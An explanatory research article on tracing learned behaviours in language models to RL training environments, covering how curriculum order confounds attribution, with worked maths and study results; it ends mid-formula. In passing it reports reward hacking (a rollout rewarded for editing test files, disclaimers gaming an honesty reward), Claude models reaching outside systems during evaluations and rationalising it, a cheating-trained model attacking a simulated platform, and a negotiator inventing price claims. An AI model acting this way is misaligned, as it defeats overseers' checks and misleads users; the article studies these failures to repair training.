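# Curriculum order and path dependence in tracing learned behavior to training environments

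## What does it mean to trace a behavior to a training environment?

Developers train large language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and each update makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. An environment is a set of tasks together with their rules, feedback and reward. A model trains in many environments and sometimes picks up a habit that nobody intended. Its developers then look for the environment responsible so that they can repair or drop it. This is a form of training data attribution, which estimates how much a given piece of training contributed to a given behavior of the trained model. Attribution is difficult partly because an environment's effect can depend on when the model trains in it.

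Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an example from the reinforcement learning run of Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2026, the company noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Some environments in the run did mention a reviewer in their prompts, and Anthropic concluded that the habit had spread from those environments. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, resumed from a saved copy of the model that predated both habits, and changed the environments so that the model would not learn them again.

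Two facts support the diagnosis of the reviewer notes: the odd word matches the prompts of particular environments, and the saved copies narrow down when the habit appeared. Together they make a good case that those environments supplied the habit at that point in the run. They don't establish whether the same environments would have done so a month earlier, but Anthropic could repair the run without knowing that.

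OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes more of the investigation. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. Investigators later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. They then compared training outputs for the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words. That reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt.

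The reward almost certainly contributed, but how much is less clear. OpenAI describes a loop in which outputs from reinforcement learning become examples for later supervised fine-tuning (training the model to imitate given answers), and it found many goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, so the effect of each change can't be measured separately from this fix.

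### Learning from several environments

Epoch AI, a research organization, says that in a training environment, the model gets a task and a set of actions, and a grader scores its attempt. The grader may be a unit test or another language model with a rubric.

A training step begins when the training program draws prompts from an environment and has the model write several attempts, or rollouts, at each. The grader, which many researchers call a verifier, turns each attempt into a number, the reward. An update then changes the model's weights. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the update rule in *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) and many similar studies, compares the attempts at one prompt with one another. An attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ gets the advantage

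*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a coding task, seven fail with reward 0, and one earns reward 1 by editing the test file. The cheating attempt has an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38, so the update makes the model more likely to edit test files. If the model instead never tries editing the test file and all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the task contributes nothing to the update. The environment is identical in both cases, but its effect depends on what the model already does occasionally, which is the simplest reason to expect timing to matter.

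Developers save the weights at intervals as checkpoints and divide training into stages, each with its own mix of data. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) defines the two basic ways to arrange domains such as mathematics and chat. Sequential training takes them one after another, while mixed training puts several in every batch so that they all shape each update.

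Current practice includes both domain-by-domain and mixed training. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, train mostly one domain at a time. They argue that this lets them tune the settings for each domain and saves computation, because answers within a domain take similar time to write and check. They also report that such stages rarely damage earlier skills, but their recipe still includes one mixed stage, for tasks that interfere little with one another, and a step called on-policy distillation to recover lost performance. In that step, the model writes its own attempts, and the best intermediate checkpoint for each domain supplies the training signal on them. *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes three single-domain stages, chosen because the developers found that mixed training often slowed progress on the harder skills. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports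 instead that sequential stages eroded earlier gains, and describes mixing four domains throughout.

An environment can still have a position in the training order when environments are mixed. The MiniMax developers gave reasoning and general tasks more weight in the early stages and raised the proportion of agent and coding tasks later. In a run like that, an environment's position is its share of the batch at each step. In a strictly sequential run, that share is 100% for one block of steps and zero otherwise. Only an environment with a constant share throughout has no particular place in the order, and even then its measured effect is a sum over all the states the model passed through.

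### Three questions in one

Tracing a behavior to a training environment can mean finding out how the behavior would differ without that environment, what the environment teaches on its own, or how much of the total change in behavior to credit to it. These three measures can give very different results.

A developer who plans a repair mostly wants to know what would change without the environment. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, give the standard measure for a single training example, the leave-one-out influence. Carried over to a whole environment *e* in the training data *D*, with *B* for the rate of the behavior, it becomes

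removal effect of *e* = *B*(model trained on *D*) − *B*(model trained on *D* without *e*).

The formula treats *D* as an unordered set. As Wang and colleagues point out, the classical theory assumes that the order of the data does not affect the result. This assumption holds for strongly convex problems trained to convergence, but fails for large language models, which often see each example once and in planned stages.

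The formula also doesn't specify what replaces the removed environment in training. The leave-one-out experiments in *LatentGym* (2026), a testbed for learning across tasks, dropped each of four environments in turn and trained on the other three for about 650 steps, so those three took up the whole training budget. They then tested each model only on the environment it hadn't trained on. This measures how well skills transfer to an unfamiliar environment, not how the missing environment influences an unwanted behavior.

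Anthropic came closer to a removal test in its alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, kept explaining away evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic searched the training record and found no single root cause for this biased reasoning. Milder forms appeared in 3.4% of training episodes early in the Mythos 5 run and 2.0% late in the run. Anthropic took the fact that the rate did not rise as a sign that the environments were not directly rewarding such reasoning.

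The company then went back to a checkpoint midway through the run and continued training with more alignment environments, which reward conduct such as stopping when a task is legitimately blocked. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, the midway checkpoint averaged about 5.2. The final Mythos 5, which was also trained from that checkpoint, averaged about 4.1, and the branch with the added environments averaged about 2.8. If nothing else differed between the branches, the gap of 1.3 points is the effect of adding the environments from mid-run onward to a model with that history. The comparison doesn't estimate the effect of adding them from the start of training.

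Testing what an environment teaches on its own requires a different experiment. Anthropic took an already capable model of its Opus class and trained it only on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In a simplified simulation of an attack on the software platform Hugging Face, the resulting model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the production models that Anthropic tested never did. This is strong evidence about what such environments can teach when they aren't mixed with other training, but it only shows the effect of the 80 environments as a group, from a given starting checkpoint.

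An environment may have quite a different effect when it is combined with others in training than when it is used alone. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) compares a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on each of four domains separately and on a mixture of all four. The mixture produced clearly worse results than separate training in mathematics, chat and instruction following, with a smaller gap in code.

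Shares are a matter of bookkeeping. The usual tool is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that adds the contributors one at a time, records how much each raises the total, and averages over every order of adding them. With two environments, and *v* for the increase in the behavior after training on a given set, the share of the environment *a* is

½ [*v*(*a*) − *v*(none)] + ½ [*v*(*a* and *b*) − *v*(*b*)].

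A hypothetical example shows how much the three answers can differ. Suppose a model shows a habit in 30% of conversations after training on environments *a* and *b*, and never without them. If either environment is enough to produce the full 30%, removing *a* changes nothing, training on *a* alone produces 30 points, and *a*'s share is 15 points. If the habit requires both, removing *a* eliminates it, training on *a* alone produces nothing, and *a*'s share is still 15 points. A developer who knows only the share cannot tell whether removing *a* would eliminate the habit or have no effect. The reviewer notes in Mythos Preview may well be an example of the first case, because several environments had a reviewer in their prompts. If so, removing any one of those environments would have had little effect.

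The Shapley value does not account for training order, even though it averages over orders. Those orders are only a way to calculate each environment's contribution, and *v*(*a* and *b*) is one number, whereas a real model may turn out differently after *a* then *b* than after *b* then *a*. Each of the three questions therefore has no definite answer until the environment's position in training is specified.

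### Content, timing and the word "confounding"

When people say loosely that an environment's content is "confounded" with its timing, they may mean any of three separate problems: missing comparisons, effects that depend on the environment's position in the curriculum, or schedules that change in response to the model.

In a hypothetical training run, one slot can come early or late while the rest of the training keeps its order. The slot holds either the suspected environment or a neutral substitute of the same length, so there are four possible runs. The figures, again invented, are the percentage of test conversations in which each run's final model shows the habit.

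| In the slot | Slot early | Slot late |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected environment | 6% | 20% |
| Neutral substitute | 2% | 4% |
| Content effect | 4 points | 16 points |

The content effect is the difference between the two rows within one column. The timing effect of the suspected environment is the difference between the columns within that environment's row, which here is 14 points.

A developer with one finished run has only one cell of the table, say the 20%. The developer can't tell how much of that figure is due to the environment's content and how much to its late position, because the two never varied separately. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that the data fit many different answers equally well. One more run, with the neutral substitute in the same late slot, gives the content effect of 16 points at that position but leaves the early column empty. The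 result of a single run also depends partly on chance. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behavior with a known cause and tried to find the individual rollouts that had taught it. With a control for how fluently the model wrote, the answers changed from one random seed to the next.

The gap between 4 points and 16 is what epidemiologists call effect modification, meaning that the same treatment has a different effect under different conditions. It reflects how the model learns, and no correction should remove it. Averaging the two gives a content effect of 10 points, which describes neither position but may still be useful to a developer who hasn't settled on a schedule. A timing effect can also occur without effect modification. If the environment added 16 points in either slot, moving it from early to late would still raise the final figure from 18% to 20%, because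 the figure for the neutral substitute also rises by 2 points.

Confounding in the strict sense requires a common cause that affects both when a model trains on an environment and how the model turns out. A scheduler that responds to the model's performance can create one. Suppose it assigns a debugging environment as soon as the model's test scores drop, and that models that are weak at programming are also more likely to cheat on tests. Across many runs, the models that had the environment early would then cheat more at the end, even if the environment had no effect on cheating. Schedulers like this exist, and there are good reasons to build them. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), the checkpoint in training sets the next round's data mix based on its own weaknesses, and it did this better than the untrained base model.

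People can produce the same pattern without an algorithm. Anthropic reviews its environments before and during training runs. During a freeze in April 2026, it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repair. Whenever reviewers pull an environment because the current model has begun to cheat in it, and return it weeks later, the model's behavior has determined when it trains on that environment.

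A schedule fixed in advance avoids this kind of confounding but still leaves the early column empty, while a responsive schedule may fill both columns with misleading figures. Records of the scheduler's inputs can help correct those figures, provided that models in similar states sometimes got the environment early and sometimes late, a condition called overlap. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) proves that recorded data can identify the effect of a single training event for a restricted class of learning systems, and the proof also requires a form of overlap.

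Rege also argues that the same content used at different times acts on different states of the learner and so counts as two causally distinct objects, and that an investigator should say which one they mean before choosing a method. If an environment was used only once, late in training, the object in question is its late use. Any estimate of the effect it would have had earlier has to come from further runs or from an assumption about how the model learns.

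## How much does the order of environments change the trained model?

The most direct way to measure an order effect is to train the same model on the same environments in different orders and compare the results. Few researchers do this, because each order requires a full training run. Two studies from 2026, one on negotiation and one on agents that shop, search and play games, include enough detail to check the numbers. NVIDIA developers have also described how they chose an order for their own models, but they report fewer controlled comparisons.

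### Three orders for six negotiation environments

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a recipe they call SocialRL to train a 4-billion-parameter model to negotiate on a user's behalf. In Deal-or-No-Deal, two agents divide books, hats and balls, and in CaSiNo, two campers divide food, water and firewood. Craigslist and Marketplace involve haggling over a price. Job Interview covers a five-part employment contract, and in Calendar the model arranges a meeting with someone who wants a different time. Each negotiation earns one reward between 0 and 1. In Calendar, for example, the reward is 1 for the user's favorite slot among those free on both calendars and 0 for the least favorite.

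The researchers first trained a separate copy of the model on each environment and tested every copy on all six. The transfer matrix here shows how each copy's score on each environment changed from the base model's.

| Trained on | Deal-or-No-Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | +0.073 | +0.015 | −0.036 | +0.002 | +0.069 | −0.024 |
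| CaSiNo | +0.014 | +0.027 | −0.009 | −0.016 | +0.030 | −0.006 |
| Craigslist | −0.019 | +0.018 | +0.265 | −0.032 | −0.035 | +0.317 |
| Job Interview | +0.027 | +0.035 | +0.010 | +0.115 | +0.072 | −0.013 |
| Calendar | +0.024 | −0.002 | −0.151 | −0.168 | +0.239 | −0.002 |
| Marketplace | −0.025 | −0.012 | +0.184 | −0.108 | −0.033 | +0.664 |

The effects of two environments on each other are often unequal. For example, training on Calendar lowers the Craigslist score by 0.151, while training on Craigslist lowers the Calendar score by only 0.035.

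Hua and colleagues used the matrix to plan this order: Calendar, CaSiNo, Deal-or-No-Deal, Craigslist, Marketplace, Job Interview. They put Calendar first so that it couldn't damage bargaining skills the model had yet to learn. They put Craigslist directly before Marketplace because training on either one helps the other, and Craigslist helps Marketplace more than the reverse. They put Job Interview last because training on several of the other environments lowers its score.

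They compared this order with an arbitrary one (Craigslist, Job Interview, Deal-or-No-Deal, CaSiNo, Calendar, Marketplace) and a deliberately bad one (Job Interview, Marketplace, Craigslist, Deal-or-No-Deal, CaSiNo, Calendar). All three runs started from the same checkpoint and trained for up to 200 steps per environment.

| Environment | Planned order | Arbitrary order | Bad order | Trained alone |
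|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.622 | 0.656 |
| CaSiNo | 0.482 | 0.465 | 0.443 | 0.503 |
| Craigslist | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.497 | 0.583 |
| Job Interview | 0.538 | 0.478 | 0.471 | 0.594 |
| Calendar | 0.742 | 0.541 | 0.641 | 0.540 |
| Marketplace | 0.803 | 0.783 | 0.698 | 0.838 |
| Average | 0.627 | 0.584 | 0.562 | 0.619 |

The paper gives the arbitrary order's average as 0.584 in the text and 0.578 in a table, but the six scores average 0.585. The starting checkpoint averaged 0.460, so the same six environments added 0.167 in the planned order and 0.102 in the bad one. That difference is substantial, but one skill, Calendar, accounts for about four-fifths of the planned order's lead over the arbitrary order. Without Calendar, the planned order would average 0.604 and the arbitrary order 0.593.

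The Calendar result is also the most interesting one for attribution. A copy of the model trained only on Calendar reached 0.540. In the planned run, the model scored 0.621 on a small validation set after the Calendar stage. With no further Calendar training, its score rose to 0.733 after the CaSiNo stage and 0.758 after Deal-or-No-Deal, then fell to 0.692 over the last three stages. It scored 0.742 on the larger final test. A developer who attributed the model's scheduling skill only to Calendar would overlook the rise of 0.112 that came during CaSiNo, where the model was trained to divide camping supplies.

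It would be just as misleading to say that CaSiNo training raises the Calendar score by 0.112, because it raised the base model's score by only 0.030. Other entries in the matrix also did not match the results of the planned run. Job Interview training raised the base model's Calendar score by 0.072 but lowered the score by 0.012 as the final stage of the planned run. Marketplace training raised the base model's Craigslist score by 0.184 but added only 0.020 in the planned run, where the model had already trained on Craigslist.

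The plan put Calendar first because training on it had lowered the base model's Craigslist score, but even that reason looks doubtful. In the planned run, the Craigslist score was 0.614 after the Calendar stage, compared with 0.397 for the starting checkpoint, which had already learned from examples of Craigslist bargaining. The two scores come from different tests, so the size of the rise is unreliable, but they show no sign of the damage the plan was meant to avoid. The matrix records how each environment affects the base model, and some of those effects change considerably once the model has trained on something else.

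It is hard to tell how much of the difference between the three orders is due to chance. The planned order's average has a reported spread of 0.004, but this comes from retesting the finished model, with ten scenarios per environment. Hua and colleagues don't report training any order twice, so the spread doesn't include variation between training runs. They also tried only three of the 720 possible orders.

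Their method of choosing checkpoints also complicates the comparison. After each stage, they kept the checkpoint with the best average over the environments used so far and continued training from it. In the planned run, they kept between 40 and 140 steps per stage, so the final models from different orders may reflect different amounts of training. Calendar counted toward this average at all six stages of the planned order but only at the last two of the arbitrary one, so part of Calendar's advantage may come from checkpoint selection.

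### Swapping two environments

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested more orders, each with fewer stages. Their five environments are WebShop (buying products on a simulated website), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a text version of Minecraft), AlfWorld (household tasks) and BabyAI (moving around a grid of rooms). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one environment until its performance leveled off, then on another, for all 20 ordered pairs. They tested each model on all five environments, so every model has two held-in scores and three held-out scores, each out of 100.

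The 20 runs form ten pairs, and the two runs in each pair differ only in the order of environments. Averages calculated from the published scores show that swapping the order changes a held-in score by 4.2 points and a held-out score by 7.0. The two orders differ by at least 10 points in ten of the 30 held-out comparisons and two of the 20 held-in comparisons. Each environment appears in both groups, so noisier tests in some environments don't explain the larger held-out changes.

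| Environment tested | Average gap when held in | Average gap when held out |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 3.1 | 10.0 |
| SearchQA | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| TextCraft | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| AlfWorld | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| BabyAI | 4.5 | 8.2 |

SearchQA is the exception. Its held-out scores all lie between 28 and 37, close to the base model's 31, so training on the other environments seems to help little with SearchQA in either order.

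The largest gap is on BabyAI. A model trained on WebShop and then AlfWorld scored 76.34, while one trained on AlfWorld and then WebShop scored 49.65. The base model scored 67.00, so the first order improved an ability that neither environment trained directly, and the second weakened it.

Xi and colleagues highlight a different pair, BabyAI and SearchQA. Training on BabyAI first beat the reverse order by 15.63 points on TextCraft and 10.00 on AlfWorld, both held out. They suggest that this order moves from easy to hard, since BabyAI gives detailed feedback while SearchQA is strict and gives little. But the same order scored lower on held-out WebShop (33.71 versus 44.36) and on SearchQA itself (38.84 versus 45.44).

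The other pairs offer some support for the idea. WebShop and BabyAI give partial rewards and tolerate invalid actions better than the other three environments do. In five of the six pairs that combine one of these more forgiving environments with one of the other three, starting with the forgiving one gave a higher average held-out score. If order had no effect, a result at least that strong would still occur about one time in nine.

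The BabyAI results also resemble a real attribution problem. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on BabyAI lowered its WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. The researchers think the model came to depend on BabyAI's list of available actions, which it didn't get elsewhere. A developer who noticed weak shopping performance after two stages of training might suspect BabyAI, and the WebShop scores below show what removing it would achieve.

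| Other environment | Without BabyAI | BabyAI second | BabyAI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 44.36 | 33.71 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 23.00 | 17.95 |
| AlfWorld | 34.31 | 25.68 | 13.60 |

BabyAI lowers the score in all six cases, so the suspicion would be right regardless of order. But the drop ranges from 2.7 to 20.7 points, and with each partner it is larger when BabyAI comes first. If later training simply erased earlier lessons, the drop would be smaller when BabyAI came first. Later training did repair some of the damage, most clearly when SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 10.25 to 33.71, but the model still ended up worse than if it had trained on BabyAI last. The comparison is imperfect because the models without BabyAI also trained for less time, since nothing took its place.

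Xi and colleagues also trained models on all five environments in sequence. They report that the final scores were insensitive to order and comparable to those from training on all five mixed together, although there was more forgetting on AlfWorld and SearchQA than on the others. They tried only a few of the 120 possible orders. By the end of each run the model has trained on every environment, so these results don't show how order affects behavior in held-out environments.

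Another experiment changed the order of tasks within a single environment. The researchers split each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones by how often the 7-billion-parameter model solved them, then trained that model and a 3-billion-parameter one in both orders. Starting with the easy tasks gave a higher overall score in nine of the ten comparisons, with an average advantage of 1.9 points. The benefit was about 3.8 points on hard test tasks and 0.5 on easy ones. The largest gap was on TextCraft's hard tasks, where the smaller model scored 52.9 when trained on easy tasks first and 40.1 when trained on hard tasks first.

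The rules and feedback are the same in both orders, so this comparison isolates the effect of order better than most. It doesn't establish why easy-to-hard training works, because the hard tasks also came last and the model may have retained more of what it learned from them. Easy-to-hard training was the best option in five of the ten cases, compared with training on easy tasks only, hard tasks only, a mixture, and the reverse order.

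### Why order might matter less in reinforcement learning

The stable held-in scores fit an argument by Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) in *Nemotron-Cascade*. They trained NVIDIA models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in five stages: human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. They argue that reinforcement learning in stages resists forgetting because the model learns from its own attempts, where old behaviors that are still useful keep appearing and earning reward. In supervised fine-tuning, the old examples disappear unless developers put them back. Reinforcement learning updates also aim for higher reward rather than a particular answer, and the domains reward similar things, such as accuracy and less rambling. Finally, the team kept the prompts for different stages separate and moved from general skills to specialized ones.

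This argument applies to behavior that still earns reward in later stages. It may not apply to a quirk like Mythos Preview's notes to "the reviewer", which might earn nothing in an environment without a reviewer. It also requires the rewards to be compatible, and Wang and colleagues found a clear exception. In an 8-billion-parameter model, training on human preferences lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, from 70.8 to 50.1. The next stage, instruction following, raised it to 90.4, and it stayed above 90 afterward. Wang and colleagues also tried these two stages in reverse order and describe the results as "much worse", but give no figures.

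The same model shows how order can affect the credit each stage receives. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose by 11.0 points during the human-preference stage, from which the developers had removed programming problems, but by only 4.7 points during the later programming stage. The developers think the human-preference stage helped because it made answers less wordy and repetitive. A before-and-after comparison would credit that stage with more than twice as much improvement as the programming stage. If programming had come first, it might have produced some of the same improvement and received the credit instead.

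For NVIDIA's next model, Yang and colleagues trained instruction following before human preferences. They write that the best order is "not a universal constant" and depends on how the model behaves and learns. In their runs, instruction training could still harm human-preference scores, but later preference training had a negligible effect on instruction following. It therefore made sense to do preference training second, to repair the harm.

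The reversal is weak evidence that the model determines the best order, because the developers changed the model and also replaced the system that scored answers during preference training. Wang and colleagues had already predicted that a stronger scorer would reduce the conflict with instruction following. The reward is part of an environment, so the two projects may have needed different orders because their environments differed.

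The agent study provides better evidence because it compared different models on the same environments. Training on BabyAI sharply lowered the larger model's WebShop score but raised the smaller model's from 15.30 to 28.36. If one environment can have opposite effects on two sizes of the same model family, an order planned on a small model may not suit a large one.

Yang and colleagues also say that careful ordering reduces forgetting but doesn't eliminate drift as the number of environments grows. They observed noticeable fluctuations on several kinds of benchmark, which is why they added the distillation stage. For mathematics, the best checkpoint to distill from was the one from before any reinforcement learning, so the stages between that checkpoint and distillation had evidently not improved on it.

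### Held-in and held-out behavior

Developers usually turn to attribution when a model behaves unexpectedly outside the tasks it was trained on. If held-out behavior is more sensitive to order, as the agent study suggests, then the attributions developers most want also depend most on when each environment was used in training.

Such a difference is plausible because the reward on a training environment pushes the model toward success there whatever the order, but several strategies may succeed equally well in training and lead to different results elsewhere. In BabyAI, a model could earn full reward either by working out a route or by relying on the list of available actions, and these strategies would have very different consequences on WebShop. Training doesn't reward held-out performance, so it wouldn't correct the resulting difference in held-out scores. This remains a hypothesis because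 Xi and colleagues don't compare the strategies of models trained in opposite orders.

The held-in gaps may be small simply because held-in scores have little room to vary. After AlfWorld training, for example, the AlfWorld scores all lie between about 86 and 94, which limits how far apart two orders can be. SearchQA is the only environment where trained models remain far from a perfect score, at 39 to 46, and it is also the only one where the held-in gap is larger than the held-out gap. This fits the ceiling explanation, but the lack of transfer to SearchQA would also make the held-out gap small, so this one environment isn't enough to tell whether the ceiling explanation is right.

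Chance is harder to rule out. The agent tests use eight attempts at each of at least 90 tasks, which gives a standard error below 2 points for a fixed set of tasks, so random variation in the answers can't explain many gaps of 10 points or more. Variation between training runs might explain them, but it can't be measured because the study reports only one result for each order. If rewards don't constrain the held-out scores, two runs with the same order could also end with different scores, and the 7.0-point average would include that variation. A balanced design with repeated runs could separate the effect of order from the variation between runs.

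The negotiation results also suggest that held-in scores are not always stable. The model had trained on all six environments by the end, yet its Calendar score differed by 0.201 between orders and its Craigslist score by 0.140. One possible reason is that Hua and colleagues stopped each stage after at most 200 steps and often kept far fewer, whereas the agent study let the model converge on its first environment. Later training can improve or worsen a skill more if the model is still learning it.

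An unwanted habit may behave like a held-out skill if no reward favors it, so it could vary with the order of training. If a reward favors the habit by accident, as the Nerdy reward favored goblins, the habit may behave more like a held-in skill, because the reward would encourage it whenever in the run the reward was applied.

One habit in these studies could have been used to test this. After imitating examples of Craigslist bargaining, the negotiation model mentioned market prices or comparable items in 29.6% of its messages as a buyer, up from 3.7%. The environment supplied no such information, so the model made some of these claims up. Hua and colleagues recognize this as a flaw, but they don't report how often it occurred after training in each of the three orders.

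## How does later training erase or mask the effect of an earlier environment?

The second environment in a training run updates weights that the first has already changed, so it can undo some of what the model learned in the first. The more it undoes, the less of the first environment's effect we can detect by ablating that environment.

### Two environments that pull in opposite directions

Suppose a behavior has a score that starts at 0. Training in environment A moves the score toward +1, and training in environment B moves it toward −1. Each phase of training closes 80% of the distance between the current score and that environment's target.

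| Training | Score after first phase | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | +0.80 | −0.64 |
| B, then A | −0.80 | +0.64 |
| B alone | −0.80 | −0.80 |

In the first row, A raises the score from 0 to 0.80. B's target is then 1.80 away, and closing 80% of that distance lowers the score by 1.44, to −0.64. Without A, B lowers the score from 0 to −0.80. The removal effect of A is therefore 0.16 when A comes first and 1.44 when it comes last, although A's content is identical in both runs.

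This ninefold difference arises partly because A moves the score more when it comes last (1.44) than when it comes first (0.80), since the model starts farther from A's target. Later training also matters. When B follows A, only 20% of A's effect remains, or 0.16, whereas the full 1.44 remains when A comes last because no training follows it.

A developer with only the A-then-B run could measure the 0.80 by testing the checkpoints before and after A. One ablation would also give the 0.16, and therefore the 20% of A's effect that survived. To calculate the 1.44, the developer would also have to know that A closes a fixed share of the distance to a fixed target, and that run doesn't establish this.

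In the example above, the ablation result shrinks because the pull weakens near the target, so B brings models with different histories closer together. They are 0.80 apart when B begins and 0.16 apart when it ends. If A instead always added 0.80 and B always subtracted 0.80, both orders would end at 0, and removing A would change the result by 0.80 in either one. When B comes second, the behavior would still disappear during B's phase, but an ablation would measure A's full effect, because the model without A would end at −0.80. So a score that falls during later training isn't enough to show that the earlier environment has stopped mattering.

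### Why two updates do not commute

The same effect appears in the mathematics of taking one small training step on each environment. Let θ be the model's weights. Each environment has a loss, a number that falls as the model does better there. The gradient g_A is the slope of A's loss at θ, and one training step on A moves the weights to θ − ηg_A, where η is the step size. The Hessian H_A is a matrix that describes the curvature of A's loss, meaning how the gradient changes as the weights move. A small move δ changes A's gradient by about H_A δ.

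If the model trains on A first, B's gradient is no longer g_B when its turn comes. It is approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A, because A's step has moved the weights by −ηg_A. Adding up the two steps gives

θ_AB ≈ θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A.

In the opposite order, B's step changes A's gradient instead:

θ_BA ≈ θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B.

The terms in η are the same in both, so the difference between the two orders is

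θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B),

with an error of order η³. The term H_B g_A measures how far A's step changes what the model then learns from B, and H_A g_B measures the reverse.

The formula is exact for the numerical example because the curvature is constant. If the losses are half the squared distance to each target, the slopes at 0 are −1 for A and +1 for B, and both curvatures are 1, so the bracketed expression equals −2. A step with η = 0.8 closes 80% of the distance to the target, and the predicted gap is 0.8² × (−2) = −1.28, which matches the difference between −0.64 and +0.64.

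The formula is much less accurate for a long phase made of small steps. With η = 0.01, closing 80% of the distance takes about 160 steps. Treating those as one step 160 times as long gives a gap of 5.12, four times the true gap, because the slopes shrink as the model approaches each target.

The difference disappears when a step on either environment leaves the other's gradient unchanged, for example because the two depend on separate groups of weights that don't interact. It also disappears when the two terms are equal. With a single score, they are equal if both environments have the same target. With many weights, a shared target isn't enough, because the two environments can move the weights toward it along different paths. If the expression is zero only at the current weights, smaller order effects can remain.

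This expression is the Lie bracket of the two update rules. Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, derived its role in sequential training using backward error analysis, which finds the smooth path that a series of discrete steps approximately follows. For one step on each of two tasks, the path descends the sum of the two losses with a bias toward flatter regions. The bracket adds a term that can counteract this bias. Dherin conjectured that this term contributes to catastrophic forgetting, the severe loss of earlier skills during later training, but ran no experiments.

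His derivation starts with any two smooth update rules and later narrows to gradients of a loss. It should therefore also hold for the average update in reinforcement learning, if that update is a smooth function of the current weights alone.

### How far the formula predicts real training

For attribution, the relevant quantity is the change in a particular behavior rather than the change in the weights. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, shows that for small steps the two orders change the loss on a third task E by about

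η² g_E · (H_B g_A − H_A g_B),

where the dot means that only the part of the weight difference lying along E's gradient counts. The same two environments can therefore show a large order effect on one behavior and almost none on another. The agent study found such a pattern in its held-out scores, which depended far more on order for WebShop than for SearchQA, although its runs were much too long for this formula to explain why.

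Sweeney used the expression to predict which of two orders would give a lower loss on a target task. For supervised fine-tuning on different kinds of instructions, the prediction was right 98.1% of the time after one step on each source and 73.1% after 20 steps. For training on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, the figures were 98.9% and 72.2%. In a longer test on text from different domains, accuracy fell from 93.0% after one step to 65.3% after 50 steps, compared with 50% for guessing.

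Those tests used plain gradient descent and mostly trained only a small part of a model's last layer. With AdamW, a standard optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients, accuracy after 20 steps was 57.1%. Sweeney didn't test online reinforcement learning. The formula explains why order matters, but nobody has yet shown that it predicts order effects in a full reinforcement learning run.

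In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) tested Dherin's conjecture on small image classifiers that learned one pair of categories and then another. Across task pairs, the amount of forgetting on the first task correlated almost perfectly with the difference in that task's score between the two orders (rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00). Kwapong calls this result "close to true by construction". A task learned last ends near its best possible score, so the score it would lose by being learned first is nearly the same as the amount the model would forget while learning the other task.

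The size of the bracket during the first 20 steps of the second task predicted how much the model would forget over the next several hundred steps. The rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.81 on three datasets where the model had learned the first task well and forgot it slowly. It was −0.12 in a network that had learned the first task only partly, with accuracy averaging 78%.

Kwapong traced the failure to the slope that remained in the first task's loss. If training on B moves the weights by δ away from where A left them, A's loss changes by about

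g_A · δ + ½ δ · H_A δ.

After thorough training on A, g_A is close to zero and the damage comes mostly from curvature. In the half-learned network, the leftover gradient on A was 94% as large as B's, compared with 2% to 7% in the well-trained networks. Training on B could then help or harm A by moving down or up this slope, an effect the bracket doesn't capture. Many reinforcement learning stages end before the model has finished learning, as those in the negotiation study seem to have done, so the half-learned case is probably more relevant.

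In the same experiments, forgetting depended strongly on whether tasks shared outputs. On the three well-learned datasets, accuracy on the first task fell by an average of 19 to 35 points when every task used the same two outputs, but by about one point when each task had its own outputs, even though the images were the same.

### What survives when training runs to completion

Linear regression is simple enough to show exactly which part of an earlier lesson survives. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022), Evron, Moroshko and colleagues studied a linear model with more weights than it needs, so that many settings of the weights fit each task perfectly. They assumed that at least one setting, w*, fits every task. Training on a task to completion then moves the weights to the nearest setting that fits it, which is a geometric projection:

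w_after − w* = P_B (w_before − w*).

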